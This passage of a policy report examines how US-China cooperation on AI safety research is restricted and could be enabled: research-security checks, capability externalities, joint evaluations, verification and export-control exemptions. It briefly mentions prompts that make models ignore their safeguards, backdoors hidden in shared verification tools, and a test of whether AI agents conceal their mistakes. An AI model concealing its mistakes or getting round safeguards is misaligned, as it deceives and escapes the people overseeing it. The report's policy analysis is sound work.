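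The Quincy Institute replies that the case for closing off collaboration assumes an American lead that no longer exists in many fields. It argues that if China is ahead, American scientists have more to learn from a joint project than to lose, and a ban would keep them from seeing Chinese progress. Findings on which country has lost more are mixed, though neither of the following studies suggests that the United States gained ground. Jia and colleagues found that the fields most affected by the NIH investigations grew more slowly in both countries, whereas Flynn and colleagues found no comparable fall in the output of researchers in China.

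For AI the argument is harder to settle, because the United States leads in some parts of the field and China in others. American companies have the strongest models, so they have more to lose from sharing unpublished methods. But Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, which American safety researchers study, and those researchers could benefit from contact with the developers.

### Thefts prevented and projects never begun

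Nobody can count the thefts that the rules prevented, because a spy who gives up when a university checks its visitors leaves no record of the attempt. The number of prosecutions is a poor substitute, since it depends on both how much theft occurs and how hard investigators look for it. When the Justice Department ended the China Initiative, for example, prosecutions may have fallen because investigators stopped looking.

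Projects that never began are almost as hard to observe, because a professor who decides not to write to a colleague at Fudan leaves no rejected application to count. Joint papers also take years to appear, so data that end in 2021 would not yet show the loss of some projects that scientists abandoned in 2020 or 2021. The studies understate the total harm if the political climate also discouraged scientists in the comparison groups, and overstate it if Chinese lockdowns hurt people with Chinese partners more than others.

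Even with perfect counts, the harms these rules prevent and the research lost because of them would be measured in different units. Papers and citations measure academic activity, and a single leaked weapon design could do more harm than the loss of thousands of citations. These measures can also understate the benefits of safety research. A joint test that revealed a dangerous flaw in a widely used model might produce one modest paper, and its absence would barely show up in any of these studies.

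## Which risks and benefits of AI safety research do the checks overlook?

Newer American guidance on foreign partnerships includes questions about technology that cover more of the risks of joint safety research than one might expect. But it does not require reviewers to consider whether a safety method would make every model more powerful, or the downsides of refusing the project.

### How large is the gap?

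Bucknall and colleagues claim that few of the general checks "focus on technology-specific nuances". In a footnote, they leave open whether existing measures are sufficient, but add that measures can stop being sufficient once a technology's security risks become clearer. In their conclusion, they go further and call the risks of cooperation on AI safety "under-addressed", which is hard to reconcile with the footnote. Their argument supports only the narrower claim that few of the checks focus on the nuances of specific technologies.

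*Safeguarding International Science Research Security Framework* (Strouse, Wood and colleagues, 2025) gives guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that universities, companies and agencies can adopt. Reviewers of a foreign collaboration consider nine topics: the partners, the technology, the benefits, export controls, military uses, patents, conditions set by Congress, funding and publication. They then judge whether the technology, organisations and individuals show signs of low, medium or high risk.

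Several of these questions are about the technology, such as how close the work is to practical use and whether it would fill a gap in a rival military's knowledge. But reviewers would ask the same about a battery or a laser, and nothing prompts them to ask whether a method for making AI models safer would also make them more capable. So the claim holds for AI safety, though the checks overlook less than they would if reviewers looked only at names and nationalities.

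### Four risks of working together

Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks that they consider especially relevant to AI safety, without claiming that the list is complete.

Joint research could advance AI capabilities everywhere through *capability externalities*, gains in what AI systems can do that are side effects of safety research. A common example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that earn higher ratings. This can make a model less harmful, but it also makes the model more useful. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that the method can instil Communist Party ideology as easily as a belief in freedom. Safety research can also remove an obstacle to using a model, since developers can't make good use of a system they can't control,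 as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out. A state that wanted new capabilities for itself would dislike sharing such research, and people who fear powerful AI might oppose the research even if it stayed within one country.

A joint project could also help a rival more than one's own side if the rival gains knowledge or resources it lacked. Evaluators try to draw out a model's full abilities to learn how dangerous it could be, and their techniques may work just as well in ordinary use. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Tests could also help a rival. RAND gives the example of a test of a model's skill at cyberattacks, which a developer could use to train that skill. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these secrets anyway, but argues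 that even a lead of a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up.

Some projects would expose secrets that have nothing to do with AI. A team estimating how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure would need to know how that infrastructure works. Inspectors who enter a data centre to count its chips might also see its security systems. An AI researcher could easily overlook this risk because such secrets are outside their field.

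Finally, a partner could use the project to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in jointly written software or using a shared computing cluster to build something dangerous. A backdoor in a tool for checking compliance with an agreement would let one side cheat without the other noticing. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. This is a good safeguard for software, but it wouldn't prevent misuse of a cluster.

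The NIST framework handles three of these risks fairly well. Reviewers look for a rival's knowledge gaps, plan how to protect controlled information, and can limit a visitor's access to laboratories and computers. They are not asked about capability gains that everyone shares, because the framework focuses on what the United States might lose to a competitor.

### From a safety paper to a faster model

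RAND reports that findings from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, have inspired more efficient designs in a few cases. One such case can be traced through published papers.

Anthropic's *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) was motivated by the hope that understanding a model's internal structures would help researchers deal with safety problems more systematically. The team studied small components called induction heads, which continue a pattern. If B came after A earlier in a text, an induction head predicts B when A appears again. The team argued that these components might explain much of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

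Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this work to build a more efficient model. Most language models rely on attention, which compares each word with the others in the text, so the computation needed grows with the square of the text's length. State space models keep a running summary instead. They need less computation on long texts, but at the time they were worse at language. Fu and colleagues tested both kinds of model on two simple exercises related to induction heads. In one, the model had to recall which item came after a special marker, and guessing would score 5 per cent. Attention scored 100 per cent, while two existing state space designs scored 35.6 and 6.8 per cent.

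The team then designed a layer called H3 to supply the missing abilities, and it also scored 100 per cent. A small model that combined H3 with two attention layers predicted text slightly better than a standard model of similar size. Such hybrids could also generate text 2.4 times faster.

Hybrids of this general kind are now common. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) lists several released models that combine attention with cheaper layers, including the Chinese models Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear. Anthropic's paper did not necessarily cause this, since the newer designs draw on many ideas, but designers still use the exercise. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026), which proposes another efficient design, includes an induction-head test. RAND notes that more efficient models particularly help developers with little computing power, such as Chinese companies under American chip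 controls.

Anthropic published its findings, a team at American universities built on them, and anyone in China could read both papers. A ban on joint papers with Chinese scientists would have prevented none of this. A capability externality from open research is a reason to think about what to publish, but the nationality of the co-authors hardly matters.

Nobody seems to have counted how often safety research improves capabilities. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, finds that interpretability has historically had little effect on capabilities, and names designs inspired by induction heads among the recent exceptions. Newer work suggests that the exceptions are becoming more common. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) presents more efficient designs and better training as possible benefits of the research. *Towards a Mechanistic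 Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes early successes, such as using a model's attention patterns to adjust the rewards it receives in training. These examples were picked by people who want the field to be useful, so they are poor evidence of how often safety papers have this effect.

### What refusing a project could cost

Bucknall and colleagues leave the specific benefits of cooperation to future work, and most of the checks also omit them. One possible benefit is that a rival's AI systems become safer. RAND argues that the United States may want this for its own protection, as it did when it shared the design of nuclear locks with the Soviet Union. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of AI far more capable than people.

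The benefit can be more direct with AI than it was with nuclear weapons, because people in one country use models from another. An American hospital that runs a Chinese open-weight model is better off if the developer has made it reliable. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and the risks spread across borders irreversibly once a developer releases the weights. The report has more than 100 contributors, including people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Huawei. They conclude that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". That seems too optimistic for research that leads to more efficient models, although the report makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property.

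Refusing to cooperate may also leave less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if competition makes developers replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work. Competition also draws people away from safety and towards making models more capable. This risk comes from a whole policy rather than from any single rejected paper, so an officer who reviews projects one at a time would never see it.

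However, safety technology can lead a rival to take more risks. RAND compares it to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage a driver to go faster. American officials decided against sharing locks for nuclear weapons with Pakistan partly because they feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had better control of them.

This could happen with AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country uses an unreliable model in 100 critical systems, each with a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year. It should expect two serious accidents a year. A joint project then halves the chance to 1 per cent, and because the model is safer, the country puts it into 300 systems. It should now expect three. Whether the project reduces the overall danger depends on both how much safer the model becomes and how much more the country uses it.

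The NIST framework comes closer than most American checks to counting the benefits of safety research. Reviewers must decide whether a collaboration's benefits to the organisation, "its mission, its nation and its employees" outweigh the risks. A safer Chinese model could count as a benefit to the United States, but the guidance on collaborations does not mention this or the harm that refusing a collaboration could do. Strouse and colleagues do say that multinational projects carry much less risk than bilateral ones and often address a global problem. The German recommendations and Chinese ethics reviews also let reviewers consider benefits, but only in general terms.

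### An interpretability study with Fudan

The professor in California and her colleague at Fudan now plan to study how Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, finds a fact in its prompt. Zeng and colleagues, at universities in Hong Kong, have done a similar study. They gave the model a short dictionary and asked it for one entry, then copied an internal signal from the model's run on that prompt into its run on another prompt that asked for a different entry. One version of Qwen3.5 gave the entry requested in the first prompt in 97 to 99 per cent of cases.

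Export controls would not stop the project, because the weights are public and the partners will publish everything. The Pentagon could not fund it, since Fudan is on its list, and the National Science Foundation's planned ban would almost certainly rule out NSF money too. If a foundation paid, the professor's university would make the decision.

A reviewer there who followed the NIST framework would probably see low or medium risk in the technology, because the study is basic research with no obvious military use, although AI is on the government's list of critical technologies. The partner would raise more concern. The framework treats a current partnership with a university in a "country of concern" as a sign of high risk, and it directs reviewers to the Pentagon's list. It calls for significant mitigation in high-risk cases, which could mean more frequent reviews or tighter limits on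 what the Fudan researcher may see, even though this project would have almost nothing to hide from her.

Asking about capabilities would raise a different concern. Zeng and colleagues say that answering their question would show which layers designers can remove or redesign without breaking the model, so a similar study might well make models cheaper to run. The existing checks would probably miss this. But everyone who read the paper would share the gain, and another team could publish the same finding, so refusing the project would prevent very little. It would also leave researchers with a poorer understanding of a widely used model. The added questions raise one more concern for reviewers, but on balance they favour the study.

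### A shared test of biological risk

The same universities also consider writing a test of whether AI models could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. They would write the questions and reference answers together and keep the answers secret. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists such tests among its priorities. It reports that models have surpassed PhD-level experts on some measures of biological and chemical misuse, and that users can consistently get round the models' safeguards.

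The existing checks work well in this case. The professor would probably need an export licence to share the answers. Under the NIST framework, export-controlled technology and technology with a near-term military use are both signs of high risk. Reviewers should also be wary when the partners do not expect to publish their results. Reviewers could identify the danger without knowing anything about AI.

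Adding questions to a test for dangerous knowledge in AI models would show more precisely where the danger lies. The answers contain hazardous knowledge, and even without them a good test could help someone who wanted to build a dangerous model measure their progress. The test would do little to advance AI in general unless a developer trained a model on it. But abandoning the subject could also do great harm, because a model from either country could help a terrorist attack the other. Reviewers would therefore have a reason to suggest a different project instead of only saying no. For example, the partners could agree on how to run the test and what score should cause alarm, while each country's experts wrote their own questions and answers.

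| Check | Interpretability study | Biological-risk test |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Pass | Probably stop the reference answers |
| Pentagon funding | Barred | Barred |
| NSF's planned ban | Would almost certainly bar it | Would almost certainly bar it |
| NIST framework, technology | Low or medium risk | High risk |
| NIST framework, partner | High risk | High risk |
| *Added:* would it make models more capable? | Perhaps, for everyone | Little, unless a developer trains on it |
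| *Added:* what would refusal cost? | Some understanding of a widely used model | Possibly a warning of a serious danger |

The funding bans treat the two projects alike, although one might help a weapons programme and the other almost certainly would not. The bans apply based on who the partner is, so asking better questions about a project would not change the outcome.

### Can't reviewers already weigh this case by case?

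Where there is no ban, a sensible reviewer could consider all of this today. Strouse and colleagues deliberately avoid a scoring system because they fear the score would become the goal. They want reviewers to use their own judgement and consult subject experts. An AI researcher on the panel might well ask about capability externalities unprompted, and a longer form would not improve the judgement of someone who knows nothing about AI.

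But reviewers tend to look for what is in their guidance. The framework's section on benefits lists warning signs, such as unpublished results and military uses, but no signs that a project is unusually valuable. Strouse and colleagues also expect decisions to vary with each reviewer's experience and thoroughness. A university with a strong AI department might then approve a project that another would reject, only because someone there thought to ask what would happen without the project.

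Reviewers with discretion are also more likely to refuse, because refusal is safer for the university, especially when most of the benefit would go to people elsewhere. Requiring them to state in writing what would be lost by refusing would not change that, but it would give a funder or an outside expert an answer to challenge.

### Can anyone separate safety from capability?

A more serious objection is that the question about capabilities has no clear answer, because safety and capability are correlated. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for this. It scores 26 chat models on general capability, using standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compares these scores with the models' results on safety tests. MT-Bench, which measures how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, had a 78.7 per cent correlation with general capability.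 The average correlation between the capability tests themselves was lower, at 67.5 per cent.

Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which safety tests would be largely independent of capability, which they define as a correlation below 40 per cent. A reviewer may therefore struggle to tell from a project's description whether it would improve safety without also improving capability. However, the study compared models, not methods. It shows that more capable models tend to do better on certain safety tests, but a new technique might still improve a model's safety score without making it more capable.

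*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes checking the technique itself by measuring how much it improves a safety goal and how much it improves performance on ordinary tasks. The paper applies this to anomaly detection, which means recognizing inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image-recognition models are usually better at this, but some methods improve it without making the model much more accurate. The same reasoning can narrow a vague goal such as truthfulness. Teaching a model more facts makes it more capable, whereas training it not to lie about facts it has already learned is closer to pure safety work.

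The US National Science Foundation has already used a version of this distinction. Its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a $20 million programme run with two philanthropic organisations, excluded proposals that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better performance on standard tasks. Applicants and reviewers therefore had to decide which proposals this excluded, even if some cases were hard.

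The test would have missed the induction-heads paper, because the paper described how models work rather than offering a technique for improving them. The gain in efficiency came later, from other people. Applicants are also poor judges of their own work. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) includes a completed checklist of this kind, and its answer on how the work might speed up general capabilities relies partly on the good intentions of the people who would use it. Few applicants will volunteer a better argument against their own project, so someone else has to check the answer.

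Nobody can measure a capability gain until the experiments are finished, which also makes the checks difficult to time. The NIST framework includes a second review before publication, when the partners could report their measurements. But if a university reserved the right to block the paper over those figures, the project might no longer qualify for the fundamental research exclusion, and the partners could then need a licence for work they can now share freely.

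## Which kinds of safety research can rivals share?

Common safety standards and methods for checking claims about AI systems are probably the easiest kinds of safety research for rivals to share. Bucknall and colleagues conclude this after judging four areas of research against four risks they see in cooperation. A project might advance AI everywhere, help the rival more, expose other secrets or give a partner a chance to do harm. They find cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations harder but do not advise against either. A project's area is only a rough guide to its risks, which can vary widely within the same area.

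### Four areas and four risks

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and standards | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
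| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Rivals can cooperate on verification and standards with less risk because they can limit the work to things they all know. Verification checks claims a developer has already made, and standards mostly record methods already in use. Infrastructure is riskier because a partner can use it for other purposes, and evaluations are riskier because some require expert knowledge of weapons or hacking.

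These ratings are the judgement of 22 authors, who did not count leaks from past projects and give no rule for telling a minimal risk from a moderate one. All of them work at institutions in Europe or North America, so Chinese experts might rate the risks differently. The ranking is also close. Evaluations rate half a step worse than verification on three risks and no worse on the fourth. The ratings also leave out benefits, so an area could rate well simply because little happens in it.

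### Checking a rival's claims

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese developer declares that it trained a model for 30 days on 10,000 chips and used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, the chips together could have performed at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ in that time. An inspector who counted the chips could confirm the claim without learning how the model works, as long as the developer had no chips elsewhere.

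Bucknall and colleagues see good reasons to develop such checks jointly. Each side is more likely to trust a method it helped build, and the method is more likely to work with both sides' equipment.

Counting chips does not show what they were doing, so some researchers want to build monitoring into the hardware, for example with a chip that records its own use. Designing this could require detailed knowledge of the chip, which its maker would not want to give to a rival. An American company would probably also need an export licence to share it with a Chinese partner. Some proposals avoid this problem by using mechanisms that do not depend on the chip's design. These methods were at an early stage in 2025, and they would have to withstand physical tampering. Spot checks on chip shipments could be a backup.

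Developing verification tools in the open, with rewards for finding flaws, guards against a partner's hidden backdoors. It also has a legal advantage, because most published software falls outside the EAR. But a spy agency that found a flaw might prefer to keep it secret and exploit it. Open development also works less well for hardware, since publishing a design does not prove that the factory followed it.

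Some kinds of verification research are riskier to share than others. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, could reveal properties of a model that its developers did not know about, which might help them improve it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals avoid such topics and stick to checks on facts that everyone already knows.

### Agreeing on standards

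AI safety standards cover matters such as how a developer should assess a model before release and what should happen if the model crosses a danger threshold. Companies in both countries have made promises of this kind. Besides the pledges at Seoul, 17 companies signed commitments published by CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry. Governments could help define the criteria for judging whether companies keep their promises.

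A shared definition of an "AI incident" is another candidate for cooperation. Governments would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they report it, what they report and to whom. The United States and China will presumably have to settle these questions for the AI incident channel they agreed on in September 2026.

Rivals could even develop joint standards for the security of model weights. Developers must keep their defences secret, but they could agree on how an outsider might confirm that the defences are adequate without seeing the weights. They would need to keep the discussion general, because a detailed comparison could reveal weaknesses in existing systems.

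Countries can manipulate standards to serve their own interests. World Trade Organization rules require members to use international standards instead of domestic ones, so that they cannot favour their own companies. According to Bucknall and colleagues, Chinese actors have used this rule to justify imposing certain telecommunications standards on foreign companies in China, after largely pushing those standards through an international body themselves. Bucknall and colleagues propose little to prevent such misuse, but they regard it as exceptional and say that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

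The United States also pursues its interests this way. NIST (2026) said that its AI centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in an international network of government testing institutes, and that the network's emerging consensus reflected many of the centre's own efforts. This is ordinary influence rather than misuse, but a Chinese official could reasonably see the resulting standards as American.

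American law already allows some of this work through the BIS exception for technical standards, but BIS has no comparable exception for verification, infrastructure or evaluations.

### Sharing tools and computing power

Infrastructure ranges from free software packages to data centers, and the risks of sharing it vary. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are programs for testing AI models. Sharing such programs reveals almost nothing about a country's own systems. They might help a developer improve its models, but developers already have many similar tools.

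Rivals would find it much harder to share a computing cluster. A shared cluster could spread the cost of large safety experiments, as CERN does for particle physics. But it could be misused, and connecting it to existing national systems could expose how those systems work.

Bucknall and colleagues point out that partners on a shared system would be more likely to notice if one of them misused it. They suggest building verification methods into the cluster, which would also test those methods. Both ideas require the partners to monitor one another's work, which some researchers would object to. There is also a legal obstacle, because a large cluster outside the United States would probably come under the November 2026 rule on remote computing.

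### Testing models together

The Californian professor's test of whether AI agents conceal their mistakes involves no weapons knowledge and no unreleased model. It still falls under evaluations, one of the two harder areas, as does a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen. The rating for evaluations as a whole is therefore of little use to a reviewer deciding on either project.

Elicitation, the set of techniques evaluators use to draw out a model's full ability, can also improve a product, even when the test covers a harmless subject. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines elicitation as "unlocking or enhancing a model's abilities after it has been trained". Evaluators need it, because without it they might conclude that a dangerous model is safe.

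Rivals could limit what a partner gains by comparing elicitation methods only for harmless abilities. Much of the general advice is already public, including the network's own guidance. A particular method that makes a model much better at, say, breaking into computers is more likely to be sensitive.

Another remedy is to hide the test data. In a secure evaluation environment, the developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the questions, and a protected computer runs the model on the questions. Ideally, each side sees only the results they agreed to release. Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that this can keep test data private. However, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) finds that current methods do not protect both sides well enough, and that evaluators' privacy is less well protected than developers'. Rivals would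 also have to trust whoever built the protected computer, which would be awkward for the Chinese side if the builder were an American company.

### How allies tested o1

Governments have tested models together, but so far mainly with their allies. The American and British AI Safety Institutes examined OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. According to their joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), they ran separate tests but worked together on the methods and interpreting the results. The tests covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development, and the institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before the release.

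The American institute tested the model on 40 public hacking challenges. The model solved 45 per cent of them in at least one of ten attempts, against 35 per cent for the best comparison model. The institute ran the challenges on Inspect, the British program, so the exercise involved sharing infrastructure as well as methods. Staff from the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency reviewed the records of what the models did.

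The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and chose not to publish its findings on biology. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 36 per cent of the institute's challenges at "apprentice" level, while the technical report gives the figure as 46 per cent. Outsiders cannot rerun the tests to see which figure is right, because most of the challenges are private.

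If two close allies run separate tests and withhold some findings from the public, rivals can hardly expect to share more. They could still discuss methods, but the o1 test depended on a company giving both governments early access to its model, and an American company is unlikely to give a Chinese institute the same access.

### What the network of institutes learned

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a better model for rivals, even though China is not a member. Nine countries and the European Union formed it in November 2024. They have since dropped "safety" from its name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

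For the first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on public question sets. Their results on primary-school mathematics differed by more than five percentage points. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the three teams shared their code and the model's answers to find out why. They found that their programs read the answers differently and set different limits on answer length. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the other two scores.

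A reading test showed how much elicitation matters. American evaluators spent extra time refining their instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, and it scored 82.7. British evaluators gave the same model basic instructions, and it scored 73.3. Most of the gap probably came from the difference in instructions. Two governments could therefore test the same model honestly and disagree about how capable it is.

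The second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) names Singapore, Japan and Britain as the exercise's leaders.

In the third exercise, in July 2025, the members tested AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Mandarin, that checked whether agents leaked sensitive information or assisted fraud. The better of two models passed at most about 57 per cent of the tasks in any language, whereas the highest pass rates in an earlier exercise on conversation were around 99 per cent. The two exercises used different tasks and models, so the comparison only suggests that agents are harder to make safe.

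The members also used other AI models to judge the agents' behaviour. The models' verdicts differed from those of human reviewers in roughly a quarter of cases and were usually more lenient. In a separate set of hacking tests, faults in the test environment affected between 13 and 40 per cent of the tasks that the agents failed, so some failures may be weak evidence of what the agents can do. The United States is not among the participants named in the full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026).

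Smaller groups have continued this work. In a joint test by the Singaporean institute and South Korea, agents sometimes completed ordinary office tasks correctly but mishandled data along the way, which an evaluator who checked only the finished work would have missed. The institute's web page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* summarises the test.

By December 2026 the network did not appear to have run a fourth joint exercise. It has moved towards writing guidance, and in July its members met in Seoul as they completed their first document on best practice. The document covers only tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards and studies of whether a model helps people do harm, which are more sensitive and harder to standardise. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*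 (2026) says that the members will next give particular attention to agents.

The members have also begun to discuss what evaluators should withhold. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the Canadian institute wrote for Canada's industry department, ISED, recommends openness by default but would withhold three things: dangerous questions and answers, methods for bypassing safeguards, and enough of each test to stop developers from training on it. Evaluators could still explain how they built a secret test and give harmless examples. The post also distinguishes between what to tell the public, trusted bodies such as the network's members, and the developer. A Chinese institute would presumably get only the public version, unless it had developed the model.

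*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) likewise recommends that the American and British institutes share some categories of information with fellow members of the network, withhold others and decide on the rest case by case.

Rivals could copy the first exercise with little legal difficulty. A group in California and one at Fudan could test an open-weight model on public questions and publish their code, so export controls would hardly affect them. They would learn about methods rather than dangerous capabilities, which was also the purpose of the first exercise. American funding rules would be a bigger obstacle than secrecy.

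### Other lists of topics

Siddiqui and colleagues used a different criterion, looking for topics that China and the United States both already care about. They collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024 and labelled 430 passages by the risk or policy each discussed. Two of the researchers then rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team did not calculate how consistently different readers labelled the same text, so these ratings are also a matter of judgement.

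The overlap was strong on telling users how a system works, making systems reliable, using AI to improve safety, and consulting people outside government. It was moderate on evaluations, outside audits and watermarking, and weak on liability and on what developers must disclose. Subjects that are easy to talk about tend to rank higher on this list, but joint research on them would not necessarily achieve the most.

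Apparent agreement can also hide differences. Both countries wanted to test models for dangerous knowledge. But American policy focused on how much a model would add to what a person could already do, while CAICT's test put hazardous chemicals in the same category of forbidden content as gambling and pornography. A model that refused to discuss chemicals might pass the Chinese test and still worry an American evaluator who knew how to bypass the refusal.

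In *Topics for track IIs* (2024), Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked what could be discussed without leaking sensitive information in unofficial dialogues between experts who do not represent their governments. Bucknall and colleagues mention one of the paper's topics, the lessons countries have learned from regulating AI. This topic is safe because most regulations are public, but it is not technical research.

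*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* ranks topics by urgency, so it includes sensitive work such as tests of biological risk. It also identifies an easier subject, protecting children from abusive images. The contributors consider the science there fairly mature and say the main obstacle is getting developers to adopt common standards and safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

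One method they recommend for this is watermarking, which marks AI-generated content so that others can identify it. Bucknall and colleagues also list watermarking under verification, and Siddiqui and colleagues found considerable agreement on it. Watermarking therefore seems a good first project. But it would do little to prevent the worst accidents, and a system that traced content to its author could help a government find its critics.

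The clearest disagreement is about tests for dangerous capabilities. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a Carnegie Endowment article, says that sharing approaches to such tests could be among the most valuable results of talks between the two countries. Bucknall and colleagues put evaluations among the harder areas for cooperation, but they left out the benefits. Sheehan starts from those benefits and accepts that testing for an ability can be close to building it.

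Sheehan proposes as a rule of thumb that if a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. The principle is sensible, but the percentages are falsely precise because nobody has a common scale for safety and capability. A small gain in the ability to design pathogens could matter more than a large gain in politeness.

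The two positions are closer in practice than they look. If direct technical exchanges seem too risky, Sheehan suggests that the two sides discuss their general approach to testing instead. Bucknall and colleagues would class much of that discussion as work on protocols, which they consider the safest area for cooperation.

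## How could the rules make room for safety cooperation?

Governments could make room for joint AI safety research by exempting some of it from export licences, explaining what is already legal, improving institutional review, or running the cooperation themselves. No government appears to have adopted any of the first three specifically for AI safety, though export officials once partly solved a similar problem with hacking software. The United States and China have begun to try the fourth, but so far this has not eased any rule that binds ordinary researchers.

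### How security researchers got an exemption

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries, including Russia but not China, that agree on which dual-use items to control. In December 2013 the group added controls related to "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences to extract data or take control. Members wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. The controls covered the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

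The control on technology also affected people who defend computers. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often has to show its maker how an attacker could exploit it, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. When BIS proposed its version of the controls in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, many of them hostile. Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licences. That year, because of the legal complications, Hewlett-Packard stopped sponsoring a Tokyo contest where researchers win prizes for reporting flaws.

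BIS dropped its proposal, and the United States asked the other members to change the text. In December 2017 they added a note that the controls on technology "do not apply to 'vulnerability disclosure' or 'cyber incident response'". Both terms have narrow definitions. Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means giving such people the information they need to deal with a security incident. A second note preserved each government's right to check compliance.

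BIS adopted the same exemption in a rule that took effect in March 2022. The rule also created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, that lets Americans send controlled hacking tools and technology to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception does not cover Chinese government users, and it covers private Chinese users only in a few cases, including vulnerability disclosure and incident response. Nobody may use the exception if they have reason to know that someone will use the item to break into a system without the owner's permission. The systems for operating intrusion software remain controlled, so a company still needs a licence to sell spyware equipment to a Chinese police force.

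BIS has even allowed disclosure to a company on the Entity List. It listed Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, in May 2019, and then issued a temporary licence that let Americans tell the company about security flaws in its products. Most of that licence lapsed in August 2020, but BIS made the part on security flaws permanent, for research needed to keep existing networks and equipment secure. BIS considered Huawei a threat but judged that Huawei's customers, including rural American phone companies, were better off if the company could fix its equipment.

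### A licence exception for AI safety

The existing proposals for an AI exception, one published in Lawfare and one from OpenAI, mainly concern tests for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers. A broader exception could copy the 2017 definitions. If the professor in California found a prompt that made a Zhipu model ignore its safeguards, she could publish it without a licence, but she would probably need one to warn only Zhipu, because the company is on the Entity List. Under an exception like the one for Huawei, she could report the flaw to Zhipu and help its engineers understand it. She still could not send them a general method for training better models, or the answers to a test about pathogens.

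This would remove the legal advantage that careless publication now has over a private warning. It would also be fairly easy to enforce, because officials could check afterwards who received the information and whether that person could have fixed the flaw. They would not have to decide what counts as "safety research".

But such an exception would cover only a small part of the field. The professor's interpretability study with Fudan does not concern a particular flaw, and neither does most work on training methods or verification. To include this work, BIS would have to list permitted activities, perhaps starting with the areas where sharing between rivals carries the least risk. A longer list would depend more on how researchers described their projects.

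AI flaws also differ from ordinary software flaws. A software company can usually patch a flaw, but there may be no known way to fix a model that people can trick, and a developer can't recall open weights once they are released. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards sometimes works on other models too, so a warning to Zhipu might show its staff how to attack an American model.

The Chinese government might also learn of the flaw. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within two days. If the ministry applied these rules to AI models, officials could receive the professor's prompt before Zhipu fixed the flaw.

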